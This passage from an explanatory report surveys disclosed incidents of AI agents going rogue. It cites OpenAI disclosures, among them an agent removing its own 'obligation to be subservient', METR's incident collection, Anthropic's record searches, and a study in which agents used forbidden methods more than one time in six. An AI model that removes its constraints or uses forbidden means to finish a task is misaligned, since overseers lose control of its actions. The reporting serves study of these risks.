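Companies have disclosed many more incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's first reports under a new disclosure framework. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the next four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of them as critical but took months to discover and disclose them.

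We can't tell from these reports how common the behaviour is, because they depend on what companies look for and choose to publish. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic and 3 from OpenAI, which may reflect how much each company publishes more than how its models behave.

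Anthropic's searches of its records come closer to giving a rate. It first searched about 141,000 records of hacking exercises in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three of the four incidents. It later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, so serious cases seem to be very rare across all the models' activity. But few of those records are likely to involve both a task that the agent can't finish by permitted means and an available way around the rules. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues deliberately set up both conditions, agents used the forbidden method more than one time in six.
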